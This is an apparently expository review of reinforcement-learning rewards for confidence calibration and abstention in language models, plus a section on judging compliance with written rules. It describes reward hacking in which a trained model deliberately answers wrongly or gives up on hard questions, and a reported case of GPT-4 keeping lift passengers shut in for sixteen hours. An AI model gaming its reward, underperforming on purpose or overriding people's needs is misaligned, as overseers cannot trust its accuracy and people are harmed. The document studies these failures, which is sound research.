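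The log penalty has no upper limit, so no finite correctness reward is enough. Clipping fixes this by keeping the confidence away from 0 and 1. If the lowest confidence the model can state is ε, the log score is safe at any weight up to 1/log((1 − ε)/ε). This limit is 0.19 when ε is 0.5% and 0.34 when ε is 5%. Raising ε therefore allows a heavier penalty, but the model can no longer express near-certainty.

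Tan and colleagues tested both halves of this fix. Their models state a whole number from 0 to 100, which the training code converts to a confidence between about 0.5% and 99.5%, so the log score is bounded in all their runs. At full weight, the score still rewards deliberate errors, because at the lowest confidence a right answer gets a reward of −4.3 and a wrong one almost 0. At a weight of 1/log 202, or about 0.19, the model no longer gains from deliberate errors at any confidence it can state.

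### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with about three billion parameters. They trained it on HotpotQA, the maths datasets BigMath and DeepMath, and a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, like the one in the RLCR experiments. In that version, easy questions keep both paragraphs they need, medium ones lose one, and hard ones lose both, so the model has to answer from memory. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

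| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 62.7 | 21.0 | 41.9 | 32.3 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 20.3 | 39.8 | 31.2 |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Correctness plus log score at weight 0.19 | 62.7 | 20.9 | 42.6 | 31.4 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1 | 19.2 | 29.2 | 31.7 |
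| Brier score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Accuracy was close to zero on every dataset when the reward was only the Brier score or only the log score. Methods that train only the stated confidence, such as *Rewarding Doubt*, avoid this problem.

On the modified HotpotQA, the doubled penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the policy stops attempting questions it is unlikely to get right. The log score, which has a higher break-even point, lowered accuracy more at every level of difficulty. Late in training, the model sometimes made no attempt, answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

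Tan and colleagues warn that during training, a model may stop trying to answer the hardest questions correctly even while its overall accuracy rises. Calibration scores can't reveal this because a wrong answer given with 0% confidence is calibrated. Comparing the model's accuracy at each difficulty level with that of a model rewarded only for correctness would reveal it.

The theory doesn't predict on which datasets accuracy will fall. On DeepMath, both hackable rewards reduced accuracy to almost nothing, even on easy questions. On BigMath, the doubled penalty lowered accuracy on hard questions by less than half a percentage point, although the model gets only a third of them right and should often get more reward by giving up. Accuracy on the unmodified HotpotQA also barely fell, to 65.1% and 64.7% with the two hackable rewards, against 65.7% with the correctness-only reward.

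Results worsened on the two datasets where the correctness-only model is right less than half the time on average; on the other two, it is right about two thirds of the time. One possible explanation is that early in training, before the model can tell easy questions from hard ones, it learns a single habit for the whole dataset, and giving up is the better habit only when most answers are wrong. Four datasets are too few to establish this, and Tan and colleagues leave the question to future work.

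A reward can meet all three conditions and still lower accuracy, as the Brier-log hybrid did on DeepMath. It reached 33.1%, 22.6% and 29.2% on easy, medium and hard questions, compared with 53.1%, 39.4% and 41.9% for the correctness-only reward. The conditions guarantee that an honest attempt earns more than a deliberate error, but not that it earns much more. For a question with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt beats giving up by 0.20 under the correctness-only reward, 0.04 under RLCR and 0.02 under the hybrid. The hybrid also penalizes a wrong answer at the highest confidence by about 4.3 points, so an overconfident model starts training with large penalties and little to gain from trying. This may explain the lower accuracy, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

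### Choosing which way to err

Every strictly non-hackable reward is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being correct, but these rewards differ in how much they penalize miscalibration. Tan and colleagues define the miscalibration penalty as E(p, p) − E(q, p), the average reward lost by stating q when the true probability is p. For RLCR it is (q − p)², which penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size equally. Other rewards penalize one more than the other.

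The function h from the theorem determines this, because its size at each confidence level sets the penalty for an error there. For RLCR, h is −2 everywhere. For the hybrid, h is −1/(1 − q), which grows in size as confidence approaches 100%, so the hybrid penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. Tan and colleagues also built a family of rewards, Overconfidence-k, where h is largest in size at low confidence, and a mirror-image family, Underconfidence-k. As k grows, Overconfidence-k approaches the correctness-only reward and Underconfidence-k approaches the hybrid. RLCR sits between the two families.

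The table shows the average loss for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Reward | Loss from stating 80% | Loss from stating 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 |

Tan and colleagues suggest that a lopsided reward may be useful when a model is too small, or the training too difficult, to achieve both accuracy and calibration. If some miscalibration will remain, the developer can choose its direction. Someone who screens medical answers and rechecks the doubtful ones would prefer a model that errs toward caution, while a developer who mostly cares about accuracy might tilt the reward the other way, closer to rewarding only correctness.

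They also argue that a model unsure of its own chances has an incentive to shift its stated confidence in the direction where a miss loses less reward. That doesn't follow from the reward itself, because E(q, p) is linear in p. A model that thinks its chance is equally likely to be 50% or 70% still does best by stating 60%. The asymmetry matters when the stated confidence misses its target for some other reason, such as unfinished training or random sampling.

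In the experiments, the rewards mostly worked as designed. Tan and colleagues measured overconfidence by subtracting average confidence from accuracy. They found the most overconfidence with correctness-only training and less as the reward moved closer to the hybrid. The pattern held across the datasets and for two other small models, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath. That model often failed to produce the required output format, which distorted its accuracy.

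### Do accuracy and calibration pull against each other?

Even a reward with the right maximum might be hard to train on if its two aims push the parameters in opposite directions. Ma, Wen and colleagues argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (ICML 2026) that this happens whenever a model is overconfident and its right answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Raising accuracy then also raises average confidence, because it makes the right, higher-confidence responses more likely. Reducing overconfidence makes high-confidence responses less likely, which lowers accuracy because those responses are more often right.

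For a single prompt, they compare the direction of change that raises accuracy with the direction that reduces the calibration loss. Their measure of agreement between the two (an inner product weighted by how strongly each parameter affects the output probabilities) comes to

−(slope of the loss in confidence) × Cov(correctness, confidence)

where Cov is the covariance across the model's possible responses. For an overconfident model the slope is positive. The covariance is positive by assumption, so the product is negative and the directions conflict.

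The proof leaves something out. The calibration loss depends on the gap between confidence and accuracy, and a higher accuracy also closes that gap, but the derivation only follows the effect through confidence. If the loss is the squared gap, the complete expression is

2 × gap × (Var(correctness) − Cov(correctness, confidence))

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and states an average confidence of 95% when right and 85% when wrong. The covariance of confidence with correctness is 0.024 and the variance of correctness is 0.24, so the result is positive and the two directions agree. Because confidence lies between 0 and 1, the covariance cannot exceed the variance, and for an overconfident model it is always smaller. The conflict that Ma and colleagues derive does arise if training treats the accuracy as a fixed target.

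RLCR scores each response against its own outcome instead of using such a target. It penalises a confident wrong answer far more than a confident right one, so the calibration term itself favours right answers when the model is overconfident. The proposition therefore doesn't explain why RLCR would lose accuracy.

The experiments are a stronger reason for concern. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems, and its average accuracy over five benchmarks was 60.4% with the correctness-only reward and 56.5% with RLCR. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, accuracy was 32.0% with the correctness-only reward and 26.7% with RLCR. Some of the maths benchmarks are small, so Ma and colleagues repeated those evaluations four times to reduce the noise. RLCR also scored lower with Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. These losses are larger than in Tan and colleagues' experiments, where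 RLCR stayed within about two points of the correctness-only reward on every dataset.

Their remedy, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), splits each response into the reasoning with its answer, and the confidence. Each part gets its own reward and its own GRPO advantage, and each advantage updates only the tokens in its own part. The reasoning gets the correctness-only reward. The confidence gets

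−|q − target|, where target = ½ × accuracy of the group + ½ × outcome of this response

Group accuracy is the share of the eight responses to a question that are correct, and it is less noisy than the outcome of a single response.

Tan and colleagues note that this reward is not a proper scoring rule. If 60% of the responses in a group are right, the target confidence is 80% for right responses and 30% for wrong ones. A model that can't tell them apart loses 0.24 on average by stating 60%, but only 0.20 by stating 80%. If 40% are right, it loses least by stating 20%. The reward therefore pushes such a model's confidence towards the extremes.

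DCPO still did well. Its accuracy on the maths benchmarks averaged 60.8%, about four points higher than RLCR's, and its calibration was much the same, with an ECE of 0.128 against 0.139. It also ranked answers better. On MATH-500, one of the five benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.86, against 0.78 for RLCR.

When Ma and colleagues ran DCPO without separating the answer and confidence updates, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258. This is their most direct evidence that the separation helps, although they tested it with DCPO's own confidence reward, not with RLCR's proper one. Damani and colleagues had less success training confidence separately, but they did so after answer training had finished, whereas DCPO trains both together.

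The separation is incomplete because the same parameters produce both parts of the response. Ma and colleagues tested a version that dropped group accuracy from the confidence target and used only each response's own outcome. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 58.7%, even though the reward for reasoning stayed the same.

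## Rewarding the choice to answer or abstain

When a model states its confidence, the reader still has to decide whether, say, 60% is high enough to act on. A developer can instead train the model to answer only when it is likely enough to be right, and otherwise to write "I don't know". A reward based only on correctness never makes abstaining worthwhile, so developers usually subtract points for wrong answers. Training one model to adjust when that penalty changes has proved much harder.

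### The argument that grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They blame the persistence of such answers on the way developers grade models. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and its argument runs as follows:

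1. Pretraining leaves a model with many questions it can't answer reliably.
2. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".
3. Under that grading, guessing never scores worse than abstaining and usually scores better.
4. Developers tune their models to do well on these benchmarks.

If two models are identical except that Model A admits uncertainty and Model B always guesses, Model B gets the higher score, and developers will tend to prefer it.

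Kalai and colleagues support the claim about pretraining with a theorem. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can be used to classify them as valid or invalid, by accepting those with a probability above a cut-off. They prove that a well-calibrated base model, one that has only been through pretraining, generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice the error rate of that classifier. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the classifier has little basis for telling correct ones from incorrect ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but it would predict text very badly, so pretraining would not produce it.

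In practice, the correctness-only reward rarely reinforces hopeless guesses directly. Eight random guesses at a birthday include a right one about 2% of the time. In the other 98% of GRPO groups, every response earns 0, so the group provides no training signal. The pressure to guess must come mostly from questions where guesses succeed fairly often, and then spread to the rest. An experiment suggests that it does spread. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on factual questions, once with the correctness-only reward and once with a penalty for errors. They scored both versions with a rule that subtracts points for errors. The version trained only on correctness scored lower than the other by 0.17 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and by 0.31 on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

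Developers have tests made specifically to detect hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests can't outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing, so the main benchmarks have to change.

A harder objection is that an incentive to abstain doesn't help a model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Terven and colleagues point out that penalising errors doesn't ensure that the model knows its chance of success. A model that has learned a common misconception will state it under any grading scheme. The argument explains why models guess when they have some internal sign of doubt, but not why they make confident mistakes.

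### A penalty set by a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose writing a confidence target t into the instructions and scoring each response as follows:

- right answer: 1
- abstention: 0
- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t)

If an answer has probability p of being right, its average score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The denominator is positive, so answering beats abstaining exactly when p is above t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. The table shows the results for the same 60% confidence at other targets.

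| Target | Cost of an error | Average score for a 60% answer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

A model that follows this rule and estimates its chances accurately is right on at least a fraction t of the questions it answers, because each answer has a chance above t of being right. But a model can also reach that accuracy without following the rule, for instance by mixing many near-certain answers with a few wild guesses. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a four-billion-parameter model trained only on correctness meets every target up to 90% simply because it gets 93% of the problems right. A test of abstention therefore needs questions hard enough that a model can't meet the target by answering all of them. It also needs to check the questions the model declined, because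 too much caution is also a failure.

### Stated confidence as an average over targets

Rewards for stated confidence and rewards for abstention look like separate inventions, but they belong to one family. Suppose the model states confidence q, and the user accepts the answer only if q is at least the user's own target t. An accepted answer earns 1 or −t/(1 − t), and a rejected one counts as an abstention and earns 0. The developer doesn't know the user's target, so the reward averages over all targets with a weight w(t):

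right answer: ∫ w(t) dt

wrong answer: −∫ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

Both integrals run from 0 to q, because targets above q contribute nothing. With w(t) = 2(1 − t), the factor 1 − t cancels in the second integral, so a right answer earns 2q − q², which equals 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q², exactly as in RLCR. With equal weights, w(t) = 1, a right answer earns q and a wrong one earns q + log(1 − q), which is the Brier-log hybrid from the previous section. The hybrid penalizes a confident wrong answer much more than RLCR does because equal weights put more weight on targets near 100%, where the penalty for an error is largest.

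This also explains why a model can't gain from deliberate errors under either reward. At each target, a wrong answer scores at most 0, and an honest attempt averages more than 0 whenever p is above the target. Tan and colleagues prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that every reward meeting at least the weak version of their conditions is an average of this kind, plus constants that never favour a wrong answer.

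Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived the RLCR reward in this way in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first circulated in December 2025. They rescaled the scores so that a right answer always earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, then averaged over targets with equal weight. The rescaling includes a factor of 2(1 − t), so equal weights on the new scale are unequal on the original. They also tried concentrating the weights near 0% and 100%. That choice gives, up to a constant, the clipped log score at the heaviest weight that doesn't reward deliberate errors.

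Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems to state its confidence, and counted an answer as an abstention whenever the confidence fell below a target level. They measured the benefit by dividing the ratio of right to wrong answers over all target levels by the ratio when the model answers everything, then taking the logarithm. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, the result was 0.806 for the small model and 0.207 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. If the logarithm is natural, the small model's ratio improved 2.2-fold and GPT-5's 1.2-fold. But each model is compared only with itself, so the figures don't show that the small model made fewer errors than GPT-5.

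The model's calibration error on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was close to that of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. A model that knows few of the answers can achieve this largely by stating low confidence on every question.

Wu and colleagues also found a strong baseline in a simpler source of confidence, the critic used in PPO. PPO is an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO, and its critic is a second network trained to predict the reward that each response will earn. The critic minimises the squared error of that prediction, which for a correctness reward is the Brier score. Its prediction at the end of a response serves as the confidence estimate and needs no extra training, because PPO already trains the critic.

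### Why one model ignored its target

Wu and colleagues had turned to stated confidence after a more direct approach failed. They gave each training prompt a random target t between 0 and 1, explained the scoring rule in the prompt, and trained the model with GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A single model should have learned to abstain more as the target rose. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, its abstention rate hardly changed with the target. It abstained too often even at a target of 0, where abstaining never scores higher than answering. They concluded that training on so many targets at once was too noisy for the model to learn a coherent strategy.

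He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific cause in GRPO's advantage formula. Consider a group of responses with only two different rewards, H and L, where H is the higher and a fraction ρ of the responses earn it. Then

mean = ρH + (1 − ρ)L

standard deviation = (H − L) × √(ρ(1 − ρ))

A response that earns H is above the mean by (1 − ρ)(H − L), and one that earns L is below it by ρ(H − L). Dividing by the standard deviation cancels H − L:

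advantage of H = √((1 − ρ)/ρ)

advantage of L = −√(ρ/(1 − ρ))

When a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, the size of the penalty doesn't affect the advantages. Suppose a group of eight has two abstentions and six wrong answers. An abstention gets a reward of 0, and a wrong answer gets −1 with a target of 50% or −9 with a target of 90%. With either target, each abstention has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58.

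In a group of two responses, where one abstains and the other answers, the better response gets an advantage of +1 and the worse gets −1. Answering therefore has a positive expected advantage whenever it is right more than half the time, so the model learns to answer above 50% confidence, whatever target the prompt contains. Without the division, the answer's advantage is 0.5 when right and −0.5 × t/(1 − t) when wrong, so answering breaks even when the probability of being right, p, equals the target, t.

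A group keeps some information about the target if it contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He et al. counted these groups during training and found that they were rare and became rarer. Doubling the group size to 16 didn't help. On maths problems, a larger share of groups then contained all three outcomes, but the abstention rates for different targets still largely overlapped, so the cancellation in two-reward groups may not fully explain the overlap.

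The same division distorts stated probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, used a log-score reward to train models to predict the probability of random yes-or-no outcomes. GRPO made the models highly overconfident, while PPO and another algorithm, RLOO, left them well calibrated. They traced the difference to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation.

For example, suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and two responses state 80% and 90%. If the event happens, the 90% response scores 0.12 higher than the other. If it doesn't, the 90% response scores 0.69 lower. On average, the 80% response scores 0.04 higher. But after the division, the better response gets +1 and the worse gets −1. The 90% response gets +1 four times in five and averages +0.6, so training pushes the stated confidence up.

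### Making the target count

He and colleagues call their repair reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets (RLEC). It subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. That restores the size of the penalty and creates a new problem, because −t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. A few groups with high targets can then dominate an update and make training unstable. RLEC therefore multiplies every reward by (1 − t)^b:

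- right answer: (1 − t)^b
- abstention: 0
- wrong answer: −t(1 − t)^(b − 1)

The average reward for answering becomes (1 − t)^(b − 1) × (p − t), which is still positive exactly when p is above t. The change affects only how much each target influences training.

| b | Right, target 10% | Wrong, target 10% | Right, target 90% | Wrong, target 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.11 | 1.00 | −9.00 |
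| 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.11 | 0.32 | −2.85 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.90 |

RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so that large penalties early in training teach the model to tell targets apart and smaller ones later keep training stable.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 15,000 maths problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, some with missing paragraphs, using targets from 0 to 90%. They tested it on eight benchmarks covering maths, science and factual knowledge. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. The behaviour of the comparison models, including one trained with Wu and colleagues' direct method, hardly changed with the target. RLEC reduced accuracy only slightly. With abstention switched off, the model got 57.4% of all questions right, compared with 58.2%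 after training for correctness alone.

The model clearly responds to its target, but when the prompt asked for 90% accuracy, its answers were right only 81% of the time on average. That is nearly twice as many wrong answers as the target allows. The shortfall was much larger on SimpleQA-Verified, where the model gets under 5% of questions right when it has to answer. Answering every question at that accuracy would have left it 41 percentage points short of its targets on average. With RLEC the shortfall was 38 points, so the training barely helped on this benchmark.

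Control was much better on competition maths, where He and colleagues varied the target in steps of one percentage point. The abstention rate rose steadily with the target, even between 90% and 95%, a range above any target used in training. As the model abstained more, wrong answers decreased much faster than right ones. The RLCR model they trained for comparison stated its confidence only in steps of 10%, so a user who applies a threshold to it has about ten settings.

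It is less clear whether RLEC beats applying a threshold to RLCR's confidence. He et al. measure how far accuracy falls short of the target, averaged over ten targets. With all questions pooled, the four-billion-parameter models had an average shortfall of 0.013 with RLEC and 0.090 with RLCR. But accuracy counts as zero at any target where a model answers no questions. A model that meets every target up to 80% and abstains from everything at 90% therefore gets a shortfall of exactly 0.090, which is RLCR's figure on four of the eight benchmarks. RLCR's shortfall on those four seems to come from abstaining, which misleads nobody.

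RLCR scored higher than RLEC with the small model (0.235 against 0.214), but RLEC scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236). The score adds 1 − t for each right answer and subtracts t for each wrong one. Each result comes from a single training run.

Removing the division isn't enough to separate the abstention rates for different targets. In the ablation with b fixed at 1 from the start, the rates nearly overlapped again. Terven and colleagues found a similar result in reinforcement learning runs that didn't divide by the standard deviation and used rewards of 1 − t, 0 and −t, which is the case b = 1. When the target rose from 65% to 85%, the share of TriviaQA questions answered fell by only 2.0 points. It fell by 2.2 points in a control where the prompt stated the target but the reward didn't depend on it.

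### Fixed penalties

A developer who needs only one level of caution can leave the target out of the prompt. If the penalty for an error is fixed at λ, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p is above λ/(1 + λ). TruthRL (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses λ = 1, which fixes the threshold at 50%. Reinforced Hesitation (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) trains a separate model for each value of λ. According to He and colleagues, Mohamadi and colleagues argue that one model lacks the capacity to serve every level of caution. RLEC's results with a four-billion-parameter model are evidence against this, at least for moderate targets on tasks where the model can partly tell when it is right.

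The cancellation also affects fixed penalties. In a GRPO group with only wrong answers and abstentions, λ = 1 and λ = 9 give the same advantages. This probably matters little for TruthRL, because the two-response example happens to produce the same 50% threshold that TruthRL uses. But raising λ to make a model more cautious might have much less effect than the formula predicts.

In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that TruthRL treats all errors alike and all abstentions alike. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions with supporting documents and found many wrong answers with confidence above 0.8, measured as the average probability of the answer's tokens. They also found questions on which the model sometimes abstained but was usually right when it answered. Their reward penalizes confident errors more than hesitant ones and adjusts the reward for abstaining based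 on the other responses in the group. For example, each abstention receives 0.44 if the group contains one right answer and five wrong ones, but −0.44 if it contains five right and one wrong.

Zhang and colleagues report that the method reduced ECE by 30.8% on average across two models and three datasets. But they kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so most of the adjustment to the abstention reward cancels out in a group that contains only abstentions and wrong answers of similar confidence.

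### Leaving the decision to a separate selector

One model can write an answer while another decides whether to show it. Terven and colleagues used an unchanged Qwen3-14B to write answers and compared two filters. The simpler filter asks the same model whether its answer is true or false, and converts the relative probability of those two words into a calibrated probability that the answer is right. The other uses a selector, a small add-on to the model trained on 8,000 of its answers labelled right or wrong, and calibrates the selector's output in the same way. Each filter shows an answer only if the estimated probability exceeds the target.

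Averaged over targets of 65% and 85%, the selector answered 30.9% of TriviaQA questions, while the calibrated filter answered 20.2%. The error rate among all the answers shown fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The table gives the results for each target separately.

| Test | Target | Filter: answered | Filter: wrong | Selector: answered | Selector: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65% | 40.2% | 23.0% | 41% | 16.2% |
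| TriviaQA | 85% | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| NQ-Open | 65% | 21.2% | 63.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
| NQ-Open | 85% | 0.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

At the lower target on TriviaQA, the selector answered about as many questions as the filter and made fewer mistakes. At the higher target, the filter showed only two answers out of 2,000, so nearly all of the selector's gain in coverage comes from that target. When Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 labels to readjust the filter's probabilities, its results stayed almost the same, so the selector's advantage doesn't come just from having more labels. The selector had learned to rank answers better, with an AUROC of 0.85 against the filter's 0.78.

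Because the labels came from exact string matching, Terven and colleagues had a person review 150 responses with help from ChatGPT. The reviewer judged that 40 of the responses marked wrong were right. The selector kept its advantage on TriviaQA after they corrected these labels.

None of the changes they tried to the reinforcement learning set-up gave a reliable gain, and even the best version's average score on TriviaQA was below the simple filter's. This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because each run used only 504 questions. The twelve runs took 23.7 hours on one machine, while training the selector three times took 1.9 hours. In use, the selector adds a scoring step after every answer.

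Terven and colleagues calibrated the selector on TriviaQA and applied it to NQ-Open without recalibrating it. On NQ-Open, it beat the filter on average but scored worse than a system that never answers. At the 85% target, which allows 15% of the answers shown to be wrong, about a third were wrong.

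## What it means to satisfy a written rule

A written rule covers responses that don't exist yet, so someone has to interpret it for each one, whereas a program can check an arithmetic answer against a known one. Rule satisfaction is a relation between a rule, a context and a response. The context matters because the same sentence about ibuprofen doses can be harmless in a reply to a biology student but break a ban on medical advice in a reply to a worried parent.

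*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind RLEC) represents a verdict on compliance as J(s, T(C)). J is the judge, C is the ruleset, and s is the scenario, which includes everything the system observed and did, in order. T is the way the judge interprets the rules, for example by their literal wording or by their purpose. Two competent judges who interpret the same rules differently can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same scenario.

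### Four questions in one verdict

He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models. One of them tells the model not to "offer specific medical advice" but allows general medical discussion. Suppose a parent asks how much ibuprofen to give a child who weighs 14 kg, and the model quotes the dose per kilogram from the packet and does the multiplication. A judge has four questions to answer:

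- Does the rule apply? Yes, because the question is medical.
- What does it require here? The dose on a packet is general information, but a dose worked out for one child looks like specific advice.
- Did the response do that? Only on the lenient reading.
- To what degree? A response that also sends the parent to a pharmacist comes closer than one that gives only the dose.

A judge that returns only "violated" leaves the developer guessing which of these answers was responsible.

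Some training methods apply rules without an explicit check that they are relevant. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own responses using written principles. Each critique uses a randomly chosen principle, and He and colleagues point out that the method includes no explicit check of whether that principle is relevant. The measured rate of violations also depends on whether conversations where the rule doesn't apply are counted. If 50 of 1,000 conversations concern medicine and the model gives forbidden advice in 10 of those 50, it breaks the rule in 1% of all conversations but in 20% of those where the rule applies.

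### Yes, no, unsure and how much

A yes/no verdict is enough for a rule with a sharp boundary. A graded verdict records how far a response satisfies the rule, and a three-valued one lets the judge answer "unsure". In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked judge models whether responses were compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous under OpenAI's published specification, and then counted "ambiguous" together with "non-compliant". Their failure rates therefore include responses that no judge called a clear violation.

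A score of 0.5 is easy to misread because it may mean that the response does half of what the rule requires, that it falls on the boundary of an unclear rule, or that the judge lacks the facts to tell whether the response violates the rule and sees an even chance that it does. More facts would help only in the last case.

Graded scores also let a high score on one rule offset a failure on another. Under the earlier rubric, for example, a response without the urgent care advice still scored 0.7. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) proposes a monitoring system that averages judges' scores on several legal criteria but also sets a minimum for each. The system stops using a model that falls below any minimum, whatever its average.

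### Letter and spirit

Suppose a company tells its assistant never to reveal a customer's surname. The assistant could follow the rule's wording and still defeat its purpose by giving a stranger the customer's initials and home address. Telling a customer how the company has spelled her own surname would break the rule as written, though it would harm nobody.

Lawyers have long argued over whether a rule's words or its purpose should prevail, and He and colleagues borrowed two of their approaches to instruct language models acting as judges. Under the "narrow" instruction, the model applies the words as written, without guessing at the intention behind them. Under the "broad" one, it considers what a reasonable designer wanted the rule to achieve. On conversations where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, all five models tested leaned towards the broad reading when given neither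 instruction. For a few rules, including one against offending non-western traditions, most models leaned towards the narrow reading. If a developer doesn't specify how to interpret the rules, the reading therefore varies with the rule and the model.

### One output or a whole course of action

A judge can check "answer in French" from a single reply, but other rules require it to see more of what the agent did. To check "ask before deleting a file", the judge must know the order of events, because the same deletion is allowed after the user agrees and forbidden before. To check "email each customer at most twice a week", the judge must count the emails, because a third one breaks the rule even if it would be acceptable on its own. A judge can't confirm that an agent has reported every obstacle it met until the agent has finished its work.

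He and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 controls an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, let a person come to harm. Two passengers want to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, and GPT-4 shuts the doors and keeps the lift still. When told that eight hours have passed and that the passengers have been shouting for help, it takes no new action, and after sixteen hours it still keeps the doors closed. Keeping the doors closed for a minute might count as protecting the passengers, but doing so for sixteen hours is imprisonment, and a judge that looked at each decision separately could miss the difference.

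### Four hard rules

A program can check the rule "Alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words" once someone has decided what counts as a word, where a sentence ends and which length comes first. The degree of satisfaction still depends on how the program scores the response. Suppose the sentences have 12, 18, 18, 12, 18 and 12 words. Only two of the six have the right length for their position in the pattern, but four of the five neighbouring pairs alternate correctly, because the response repeated a length once and then resumed alternating. Each scoring method gives the same result every time, but the response mostly fails under the first and mostly succeeds under the second.

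Applying the rule "Do not give regulated advice" takes judgement. Suppose a user writes that she is 58, has £40,000 in savings and wonders whether to buy bonds or shares. The model replies that people close to retirement often hold more bonds. This is a general statement, but the user will reasonably take it as a recommendation. A list of banned phrases wouldn't catch it, and a ban on all talk of bonds would also block a lesson on their history.

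The rule "be concise" is hard to apply partly because concision is a matter of degree. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish ambiguity, where a term has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has a fuzzy edge. "Concise" is both ambiguous and vague. It can mean short or free of wasted words, and a dense 600-word explanation of tax residence may be concise only in the second sense. Even after choosing one meaning, we still have to decide how many words are too many. A 200-word limit would settle that, but the two-word difference between 199 and 201 would then decide whether a response follows the rule.

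A rule can also conflict with what the user wants. In one of the scenarios that Zhang and colleagues generated, a user is about to present to a board and asks for a paragraph saying that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. If the developer's rule is to state uncertain claims as uncertain, the model has to break the rule or disappoint the user. Whether the response satisfied the rule is a separate question from whether the model should have followed it. If a judge marks the rule "satisfied" because the user asked for an exception, the developer can no longer count how often the model breaks the rule to do what users ask.

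If the ruleset also tells the model to follow such requests, no response satisfies every rule. Zhang and colleagues looked for this kind of fault by finding scenarios where all five OpenAI models they tested failed the specification. By majority vote of three judges, all five failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the models responded most differently. They reason that if quite different responses all fail, the specification is probably at fault. That is plausible, although models from one company may also share a weakness from their training.

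### An error rate without an answer key

If a dataset gives 406 as the answer to 17 × 24, anyone can multiply again and correct it to 408. When a rule is ambiguous, careful readers can have all the facts and still disagree about whether a response breaks it, so there may be no agreed correct label. The error rate, which is the share of responses labelled as errors, then depends on who reads the rule.

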